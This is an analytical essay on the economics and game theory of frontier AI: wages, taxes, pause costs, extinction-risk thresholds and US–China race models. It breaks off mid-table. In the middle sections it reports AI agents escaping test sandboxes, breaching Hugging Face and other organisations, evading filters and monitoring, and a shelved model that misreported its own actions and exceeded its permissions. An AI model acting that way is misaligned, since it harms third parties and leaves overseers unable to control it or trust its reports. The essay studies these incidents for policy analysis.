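A central bank can prevent this by cutting interest rates, which encourages investment and can turn the slump into a boom. But at first, real wages must fall to keep everyone employed, and employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise. Later, weak consumption may require interest rates below zero, which central banks can hardly deliver. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour to help. They say only that policy could decide between a slump and a boom, and do not predict a slump.

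In the simulations in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labour's share of income also depends on how fast AI is adopted. The share falls gradually and manageably if adoption is slow, but collapses towards zero if adoption is rapid and there is no policy response. A large and immediate fiscal response keeps it above 40 per cent.

Governments might also worry about losing revenue, since they raise much of it by taxing wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, warn that AI threatens traditional tax bases by reducing demand for human labour, and they expect the main tax burden to shift elsewhere. But John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid growth from AI would raise American federal revenue by up to $216 billion, or 3.3 per cent, by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current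 Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if labour kept its 2026 share of income, because the United States taxes capital income more lightly than wages. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) cautions that nobody knows how far labour's share will fall or what Congress would spend on displaced workers.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) compares four possible futures. In the mildest, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the economy. After thirty years, the economy is 16 per cent larger and federal debt is lower by 39 per cent of national output than they would otherwise be. Only 2 of those 39 points come from extra revenue, while 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy, which voters might not accept. In the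 harshest future, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and all the added income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* notes that AI improves the budget outlook in all four cases, although debt still rises. That improvement is partly assumed, because every scenario includes faster productivity growth and none includes a slump in demand.

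If wages and tax receipts did fall, a government could act without its rival's consent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend taxing each automated job by the amount of harm it does to other firms. In the example where AI costs 80, the tax would be 30, so no firm would pay it to save 20. They find that taxing profits or paying everyone a basic income would not change firms' decisions.

Foreign competition makes it difficult for a country to act alone. ITIF (2026), a think tank that favours technological innovation, objects to redesigning taxes on the assumption that AI will permanently destroy labour income, and warns that heavier taxes on capital could slow AI adoption and reduce American competitiveness. If both countries feared this, each might tax automation only if the other did. Lost wages could then give them an economic motive for an international agreement, but it would cover how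 fast firms replace workers and would not necessarily limit the capability of the best AI systems.

### Would a pause leave gains unused?

If firms are slow to use the AI they already have, pausing development of more capable systems may cost a country little at first. Suppose existing systems could eventually raise national income by 10 per cent, but firms reorganise so slowly that they add only 1 point a year. Better systems would raise the eventual gain to 20 per cent. A three-year pause would cost the country nothing, because firms would still be working towards the first 10 points when it ended. A fifteen-year pause would leave the country 5 points behind.

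The calculation changes if better systems are also easier to adopt, for instance because they make fewer mistakes. If they let firms realise 2 points a year instead of 1, the same three-year pause would leave the gain 3 points lower by its end.

Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task from people. At least 87 per cent of the private sector's productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, or 57 per cent if σ is only 0.1. Limits on frontier AI would do roughly the opposite. They would stop the best systems from becoming more capable but would still allow firms to use existing ones for new tasks, which is the kind of progress whose absence removed most of the growth in this estimate.

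This makes a pause cheap only if firms are well behind what the technology allows, with a backlog of tasks that existing AI could already do more cheaply than people. In Jones and Tonetti's model there is no backlog, because firms automate each task as soon as a machine becomes the cheaper choice, so the switch itself brings no gain. The gains come afterwards, as the machines keep improving, and freezing the machines' capability would end them.

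Firms seem to be behind in adopting AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent over eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. Some of the others may have no use for AI or may not trust it yet, so the backlog may be smaller than the remaining 78 per cent. But existing systems could plausibly bring large gains for several years, especially since a limit on capability need not stop engineers from making them cheaper to run.

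A pause would affect AI developers much sooner than it would affect the country. Once the leading models stopped improving, imitators could catch up, prices would fall towards running costs, and companies that had borrowed to build data centres for the next generation might struggle to repay. Their users would benefit from the lower prices. AI companies could therefore call a pause an economic disaster, and this would be true of their own finances even while national income kept rising.

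During a pause, whichever of the two countries put existing AI to work faster would also gain income relative to the other, and China's industrial policy already concentrates on adoption. An American government might therefore hesitate to pause, even if pausing cost the United States very little.

### What AI earned in 2026

The evidence from 2026 looks contradictory unless one considers who received the gain. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on programmers. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed firms for *The state of AI in 2026*, including on their use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Sherwood News and Axios reported OpenAI's revenue, and Tom's Hardware reported investment plans.

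| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Coding activity with AI | Up by as much as 180% |
| Software releases | Up 30%, with no matching rise in downloads |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are expanding their use of AI agents | From 27% to 40% in a year |
| Firms reporting any effect on operating profit | Flat at 37% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | From over $20 billion in 2025 to a reported $70 billion or so in September 2026 |
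| Investment by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | From $410 billion in 2025 to a planned $725 billion in 2026 |

The figures on programming fit the weak-link explanation. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to decide what is worth building, test it and find someone who wants it. The figures also fit the idea that firms need time to reorganise, in which case releases should catch up over the next few years.

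McKinsey's survey result is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. Firms may be spending on AI without much benefit so far, or they may be saving money and passing the savings on to customers because their competitors are doing the same. In the second case, the country gains even though company profits don't change.

OpenAI's revenue is the strongest evidence that customers will pay for more capable systems despite cheap imitations. But Axios relied on unnamed sources for the latest figure, and a company can sell a great deal of AI and still lose money because of what it spends on training and computing power. The investment figures show what four companies expect AI to earn, but they may be building too much, as railway and telephone firms once did.

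There is little sign yet of a general loss of wages. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in August 2026 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but the title of their study begins *No Widespread Displacement*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to individual companies such as the payments firm Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February and said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. However, employers may blame AI for job cuts they are making for other reasons.

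Weak links and slow adoption already reduce the economic return on capability, and price competition has removed most of the profit from older systems. But new capability still brings in revenue for developers, and none of the published forecasts above shows AI making the United States poorer. Of these conditions, slow adoption best supports the case for restraint, because it means a country would lose little income from a temporary limit even if AI succeeds.

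### Racing without a profit

Even if all the conditions held, and new AI systems earned their developers nothing and added nothing to national income, the systems could still be worth having in a war. Weak links hold back an economy because it needs every task to go well, but an attacker may need only one of the enemy's tasks to fail. Jones (2026) makes this point about misuse in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. An AI system that is superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output, yet someone could use it to do great harm by hacking the financial system.

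*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, says that the model's long delay before explosive growth may give humanity time to deal with AI's existential risks. This may be too hopeful, because the delay applies to growth, and military and cyber capabilities could arrive decades earlier. A government that expected this would have a security motive to race throughout the period when AI was economically disappointing.

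Disappointing returns would still change who paid for the race. The $725 billion that four American companies planned to invest in 2026 is not far below annual US military spending. If investors withdrew, a government that wanted to stay ahead would have to fund training and computing power from its own budget, probably on a smaller scale. Finance ministers on both sides would then have a reason to want a limit, as they did with battleships in 1921, though each side would still have to feel safe under it.

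## When would poor control over AI systems stop capability from paying?

A more capable AI system adds income only if someone can safely put it to work. Suppose a firm's present system does work worth 70 a year and costs 30 to run, which leaves a profit of 40. A more capable system does work worth 100 and costs 40, which would leave 60. But this system sometimes goes beyond its instructions, so the firm has to spend 15 on supervising it, and its mistakes cost another 10. That leaves 35, so the firm earns more by keeping the old system.

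The developer can do even worse if it is afraid to release a system, because it has paid for the training and earns nothing back. If the system can also break out of a test environment, the developer must pay to contain it even though no customer ever uses it. OpenAI had both problems in 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

In July, during tests of their hacking skills, several OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally. The models, which were running with reduced safeguards, sent messages through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet.

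OpenAI then stopped the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" to research without giving a figure. It does report that ongoing monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The largest planned training run was still on hold when this statement appeared on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

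Anthropic had similar trouble. Anadolu Agency reported in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The cost of that pause does not seem to be public.

OpenAI paused again in September. An agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The company stopped that run, and later stopped all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

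The incident happened on 20 September and training resumed on 1 October, so this pause lasted at most eleven days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of these organisations presumably had to investigate at their own expense.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

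On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to the Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without human help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

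*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety work involves a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Developers want an agent to stay within its limits, but they also don't want it to give up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent but worse at staying within its limits. It was more capable but, in OpenAI's judgement, unfit to sell, which is the kind of case the argument depends on.

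OpenAI has not said how much income it lost, but the earlier example of a developer that earns 20 a year until imitators catch up illustrates how much a delay can matter. With a nine-month lead, the developer earns 15, which covers the training cost of 12 and leaves a profit of 3. If the imitators still arrive on the same date, a seven-week delay costs the developer about 2.7, nearly all of that profit. Poor control therefore costs developers the most when price competition is strong.

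Producing a replacement also took OpenAI roughly seven weeks. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and claims that the new model beats GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI cut the price per token by 20 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

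The Romanian report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) mentions stricter filters for requests about hacking. Such filters protect against dangerous users, but GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was exceeding its users' instructions. The release of GPT-6.2 suggests that OpenAI either fixed this fault or decided it was tolerable.

### Why revenue kept rising

OpenAI still had new products to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that extra safety testing had delayed GPT-6 Astra and that OpenAI limited the model's most powerful hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. A developer can therefore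 hold back the riskiest part of a system and sell the rest.

OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third, the quarter of the break-in and both pauses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 per cent from more than 140 per cent the quarter before, but very few companies of that size have grown so fast. Investors valued it at $1.8 trillion in November after it went public, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026).

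OpenAI's annualised revenue has reached $50 billion, more than double the figure for 2025. A September report had put it at about $70 billion, which Mills (2026) corrected in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

OpenAI still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Business Today's *OpenAI's revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. It lost $10.1 billion in the second quarter, before the break-in, so the break-in can't have caused most of the third-quarter loss. Its total operating costs rose by about $4 billion between the two quarters, but it is unknown how much of that went to security.

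These results show that customers kept buying despite the incidents, but not what OpenAI would have earned without them. A delay at one company can also benefit a domestic competitor, in which case the country loses less income than the company does.

### How much risk of extinction is faster growth worth?

For a country, the worst result of poor control is much larger than a delayed product. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. He measures the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life as

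*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or *ū* + log *c* when γ = 1

Here *c* is consumption, with the average American's consumption today set at 1, and γ measures risk aversion, or how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a value of zero, and the constant *ū* raises the value of being alive above that. Jones sets *ū* so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, based on American estimates of roughly $250,000 for the value of a year of life and average annual consumption of about $40,000.

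When γ is 2, this makes *ū* equal to 7, so wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*. An American today has a wellbeing of 6. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5, and multiplying consumption by ten raises it to 6.9, but no level of consumption can raise it above 7. When γ is 1, wellbeing has no upper limit.

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further consumption, so at some point they should stop using AI. With γ at 1, they should stop after 40 years, when consumption is 55 times higher and the total risk has reached 33 per cent. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, they should not start at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones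 made up these annual risks, and a small disagreement about them can completely change the answer.

The second model has a single risk, which society takes once, when it adopts AI. Otherwise growth would stay at 2 per cent and 1 per cent of people would die each year. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
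| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies little more risk than 10 per cent growth does, because wellbeing is already close to its ceiling. But extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. By Jones's formula, halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 26 per cent when γ is 2, even if growth were no faster. Most of the case for taking a large risk therefore depends on medical progress, and it weakens if narrower AI systems could deliver much of the same progress.

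Smaller economic gains would justify less risk. If weak links held growth to 4 per cent instead of 10, the 4.9 per cent threshold would fall to 2.5 per cent. Poorer people should be more willing to accept risk, because they gain more from extra consumption. In the first model, with γ at 2, a country half as rich as the United States would keep using AI for about eleven years and accept a total risk of about 11 per cent. So two governments with the same beliefs about AI could want to stop at different times.

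AI would still raise expected income at Jones's thresholds. Forty years of 10 per cent growth would multiply income by 55, compared with 2.2 for 2 per cent growth. Even with a 90 per cent chance of extinction, a government that counted extinction as zero income would expect 5.5 times today's income, so it would accept the risk. A government that stopped at one of his thresholds would be giving up expected income to protect lives, including those of its citizens, so its motive would be mainly security.

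The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Jones notes that many people disagree, and their view would lower the thresholds. He leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which could make delay sensible even when the present risk is below the threshold.

### Why uncertain damage favours slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study that possibility for damage short of extinction. In their model, society does not know at first how harmful a new technology will be, but it can learn over time. They find that industries should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

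The case for waiting to adopt AI depends on the damage being hard to reverse. Suppose an industry could earn an extra 10 this year by adopting AI, but there is a one in four chance that the technology will cause damage of 50 that nobody can undo. If everyone will know in a year anyway whether it is harmful, adopting now brings a gain of 10 and an expected loss of 12.5, so it is better to wait. If the industry could instead return to its old methods at a cost of 20, the expected loss would be only 5, and it should adopt at once.

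Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the damage it could do is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. An industry that has adopted the technology and cannot easily switch back then faces more damage as the technology becomes more powerful. An industry that waits gives up some early gains but can still collect the later ones if the technology turns out to be safe.

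Firms will adopt AI too fast if other people suffer part of the damage. Applying the same rule to every industry helps but usually isn't enough, because some industries carry more danger than others. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes a proposal to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on particular industries.

This is an economic argument for adopting AI more slowly, but it does not directly support a limit on training. A country could keep developing more capable systems while restricting their use in hospitals or power stations until it knew more. The Hugging Face break-in shows the weakness of that approach, because the model mainly responsible for it was not for sale. Delaying a system's adoption does not prevent the damage it can cause during testing.

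### Who pays, and when the damage appears

A developer can profit from a system that makes its country poorer. Suppose a system earns its developer 30 a year after all other costs and gives users a further benefit of 10. It also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs outsiders 5,000. The expected damage is 50 a year, so the country is 10 worse off. But if the developer would go bankrupt after losing 1,000, its own expected loss is only 10, and it still comes out 20 ahead. It would also report a profit in almost every year.

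Making developers pay for more of the damage would bring their interests closer to the public's, but it could also discourage useful inventions. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo, which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after the law threatened to make more firms liable for faulty products.

Companies can also withhold models whose release would raise national income. OpenAI may have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly to protect its reputation, even if the value of the model's useful work would have exceeded the damage from its mistakes. A decision not to release a model is therefore imperfect evidence of how the model would have affected national income.

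Another problem is that failures of control may be discovered late. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty about its own actions would have made late discovery more likely, because users who rely on an agent's reports would learn of its mistakes late or never. A government that looked only at sales could conclude that capability was paying while undetected damage accumulated.

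Better methods of control could restore the gain, and developers have a strong commercial reason to find them, because an agent that stays within its instructions is worth more to customers. After the July break-in, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack targets it had no permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and within a month the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at staying within its limits.

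The known cost of control is still small compared with the gains from capability. If GPT-6.2 Astra really does a task for a third of what GPT-6 Astra cost, monitoring that added a fifth to the newer model's cost would raise it to only 40 per cent of the older model's. Governments may also find research on control worth paying for. Jones (2025) calculates in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's national output per person. As long as spending can still reduce the risk, a government has an alternative to giving up the technology.

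### What a government would have to observe

One shelved model and a few short pauses don't show that more capability has stopped paying. A government would need evidence of a longer and wider failure:

- Several leading developers would be withholding their newest systems, and for longer than competitors need to catch up.
- Customers would choose older systems even when the new ones cost no more.
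- The cost of control would grow faster than the value of the work that new systems do, despite heavy spending on research.
- The damage to everyone, including people who never bought the system, would exceed the extra income.

The first two signs did not appear in 2026, when OpenAI replaced its withheld model within two months and sales grew quickly. Checking for the third would require accounts that separate spending on control from other costs. To check for the fourth, a government would need developers to report incidents and victims to report losses, and it would have to keep counting both for years after a system went on sale.

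A government cannot estimate the risk of extinction by counting past cases, so it would have to rely on the judgement of experts who disagree. It would then have to choose the highest risk it would accept, which could reasonably be 2 per cent or nearly 30, depending on how averse it is to risk and how much it hopes AI will improve medicine. If it concluded that the risk was too high, it would have a reason to stop while its AI companies were still growing, unless its rival would create the same danger anyway.

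## When is a mutual pause in each state's own interest?

A mutual pause is in a state's own interest when the state fears losing control of AI enough to give up the chance of winning the race alone. Researchers have used game theory to work out how much fear that takes. Their answers depend on numbers that nobody has measured, but the models show which changes would make a pause more attractive. Removing the economic gain from racing would help, though it would probably not stop a race already under way.

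### A simple example

This example simplifies a model by Roussel and colleagues. In it, the United States and China are equally good at AI, and each chooses whether to pause or to race for ASI. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that keeps its system under control is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. The loser gets nothing if W is 1, but gets 0.6 if W is 0.4, perhaps because it shares in the winner's discoveries.

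A state that races alone is sure to build ASI first, but because it skimps on safety, there is a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe, which would give both states a payoff of −C. If both pause, they take the time to make ASI safe, and each is equally likely to have it first. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 1 − W/2 from a mutual pause and 0.85 − 0.15C from racing alone.

When W is 1, the pause is worth 0.5, and racing alone is worth less than that only if C exceeds 2.33. When W is 0.4, the pause is worth 0.8, and C only has to exceed 0.33. Because total defeat is worth 0, a C of 2.33 means that catastrophe is 2.33 times as far below total defeat as victory is above it. A government that thinks extinction is no worse than total defeat has a C of 0, and it will race when W is 1.

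The table gives a state's payoffs when W is 1:

| Outcome for a state | C = 2 | C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.125 | −0.175 |
| It pauses alone | −0.3 | −0.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 2 and a trust dilemma when C is 4. In both cases, a state does better to race if its rival races. The rival will run the 15 per cent risk anyway, so a state that pauses alone gives up its chance of winning and is no safer.

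### If racing stopped paying

Now suppose that racing also brings a state an economic gain of 0.1, for instance from selling the systems it builds along the way, and that the state keeps this gain even if the race ends badly. With W at 1, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.15C, so a state prefers the mutual pause only if C exceeds 3.

If the gain then disappeared, a government with a C of 2.5 would change its mind, because its payoff from racing alone would fall from 0.575 to 0.475, below the 0.5 it gets from a mutual pause. A government with a C of 2 would still race, because it values the prize enough to do so without any profit.

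Even the government that changed its mind would still race if it expected its rival to. With W at 1, a state whose rival races gets a payoff 0.425 higher from racing than from pausing, whatever the value of C. It would pause alone only if racing imposed a loss of more than 0.425, over four times the economic gain in the example. Mutual racing therefore stays stable if capability merely stops bringing economic gains.

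The economic gain also raises the level of trust a state needs before it pauses. With C at 4, a state that earns the extra 0.1 should pause only if it is at least 78 per cent sure that its rival will pause too, compared with 63 per cent without the gain.

### Why rivals cut corners

The risk of racing depends partly on how much safety work the racers skip. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

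Suppose skill also varies between 0 and 1, and no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. By the model's formulas, two teams with maximum enmity each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five such teams, the risk is 80 per cent. Two teams with half the maximum enmity take full precautions, so the risk is zero.

More information increases the risk in these cases. If both teams know each other's skill, the risk is 67 per cent at maximum enmity and 42 per cent at half that level, because a leader that sees a rival close behind will skip safety work to stay ahead. Inspectors who verify a pause may also learn how close the race is, and that knowledge could make the race more dangerous if the agreement later collapsed.

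### Does a decisive weapon make racing foolish?

Armstrong and colleagues do not let a disaster be worse than the most bitter defeat, so in their model fear of extinction can never outweigh fear of a rival. *The Manhattan Trap* allows it to. Americans who favour racing usually assume that the first state with ASI will gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and reply that it makes the race more dangerous:

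- If ASI could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories before anyone finished building it. It might hope to keep such an attack limited.
- ASI would give a sudden advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that is also when humans are most likely to lose control of it.
- Whoever controlled ASI would have overwhelming power at home as well. The United States could win the race and lose its democracy.

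They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with a payoff to each state of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. They print a payoff of 0 for racing alone and 2 for holding back alone, which would make restraint best in every case, so they presumably meant the reverse. With those two numbers swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

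On that basis they argue that verification could be far from perfect, and they expect satellites to spot the enormous data centres that ASI would need. But the one-in-nine threshold is low only because they set the value of joint restraint at ten times that of a race. In the earlier example, with C at 4, a state needed to be 63 per cent sure.

Their case also relies on states being able to tell an ASI project apart from ordinary AI development. They think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail because civilians and militaries already use the technology widely, whereas nobody yet depends on ASI. The two are harder to tell apart when companies train increasingly capable systems to sell, as they did in 2026.

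The two governments have not acted as if they were in a trust dilemma with so much to gain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why both are speeding up investment in AGI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Under standard investment theory, such great uncertainty is a reason to wait. Tan models the race as a game of pre-emption, in which waiting lets the rival move first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that cooperation could become possible once a model includes existential risks that accumulate over time.

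### Income earned during the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, models two countries choosing between cautious and accelerated development. Suppose that being first to AGI is worth 10 and being second is worth 4. If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first, and a country that accelerates alone has an 80 per cent chance. Accelerating alone therefore adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, which is worth 1.8 (30 per cent of the difference between 10 and 4). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared danger from accelerating reduces each country's expected value by less than 1.8, and in a trust dilemma if the reduction is larger.

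Abraham and colleagues then add the income that countries earn before AGI arrives, the part of their model that bears most directly on whether capability is profitable. Suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, so the countries expect nine years of income first. Suppose also that the danger lowers a country's payoff by 3, which is 1.2 more than the gain from accelerating alone. If accelerating alone also brings an extra 0.2 a year, the total over nine years is 1.8, which exceeds the 1.2 shortfall, so the country accelerates despite the danger. Without the extra income, it prefers joint caution.

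A yearly loss could support restraint even between countries that think the prize is worth the danger. If the danger reduces a country's payoff by only 1, accelerating alone has an advantage of 0.8. If acceleration also loses 0.1 a year, nine years of losses total 0.9, which makes joint caution the better choice. But if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving each year, the country expects only one year of losses, and 0.1 is far too little to deter it. Disappointing profits are therefore a weaker reason for restraint the closer governments think AGI is.

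Losses of this size would not end a race that had already begun, because a country that chooses caution while its rival accelerates avoids 0.9 in expected losses but gives up 1.8 in the contest for first place.

Countries can also respond to each other from year to year. Abraham and colleagues consider a strategy in which both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough away, this strategy can sustain caution as long as joint caution benefits each country more per year than joint acceleration. It works only if each country can detect what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same rewards and dangers, which they acknowledge may be untrue.

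### Four kinds of contest

The full model by Roussel and colleagues has four variables. Besides the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control, it includes the gap in capability between the leader and the follower, and technological uncertainty, which makes the race harder to predict. Different values lead to four "strategic worlds":

| World | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
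| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so costly that racing offers no real gain |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each wants to pause, but only if the other does |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe, most often when the two are nearly level |

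For two equal states, the model's formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 2.3 | Never |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Uncertainty strengthens the case for pausing because a careful state might still win. With uncertainty at 0.1, a state that pauses while an equal rival races has an 18 per cent chance of building ASI first, in which case there is no catastrophe. In the RAND model, by contrast, one reckless country exposes both to the full danger whoever wins, so the other country's caution alone never makes anyone safer.

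"Pause" here means a slower programme with full safety precautions, which is why a state that pauses can still have an 18 per cent chance of winning. A state that really stopped training would have little chance. The formulas assume that one state always ends up with ASI and that a mutual pause makes it perfectly safe. These assumptions suit a temporary moratorium better than an open-ended ban. In the first example, if neither state ever built ASI under a ban and each valued that outcome at 0.3, a state would prefer the ban to racing alone only if C exceeded 3.67.

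A capability gap can give the leader a reason to pause while the follower still has a reason to race. Suppose that the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, with W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance rises from 10 to 33 per cent. The formulas imply that the leader should pause once C is above about 1, even if the follower races, and that the follower should race against a paused leader until C is above 3.7. If both governments put C at 2, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it.

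The American government says it leads in AI development, and it refuses to slow down. Given these numbers, either it estimates that C is below 1 or it does not reason as the model assumes.

Roussel and colleagues also chose the 15 per cent risk. They base it on surveys in which the median forecast of human extinction is often around 5 per cent, but many researchers think wider disasters are more likely. A 5 per cent risk would raise the threshold in the first example from 2.33 to 9, and a 30 per cent risk would lower it to 0.67.

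### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Two states that both want to pause each need enough time to respond if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how that time changes during a pause, and offers the calculation as a test for proposals such as Plan A from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Under Plan A, the United States and China would pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

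The follower in Gan's example is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and at first learning accounts for 81 per cent of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

If both states pause and the follower later breaks out in secret, the gap in capability is the same as on the first day, but both countries have kept installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which in his model doubles the capacity for research every year. A breakout on the first day takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After one year of pausing it takes 8.6 months, and after two years it takes 5.7. The leader must discover the breakout and restart within that time.

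To find out how long the agreement can last, Gan gives each state these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome for a state | Payoff |
|---|---|
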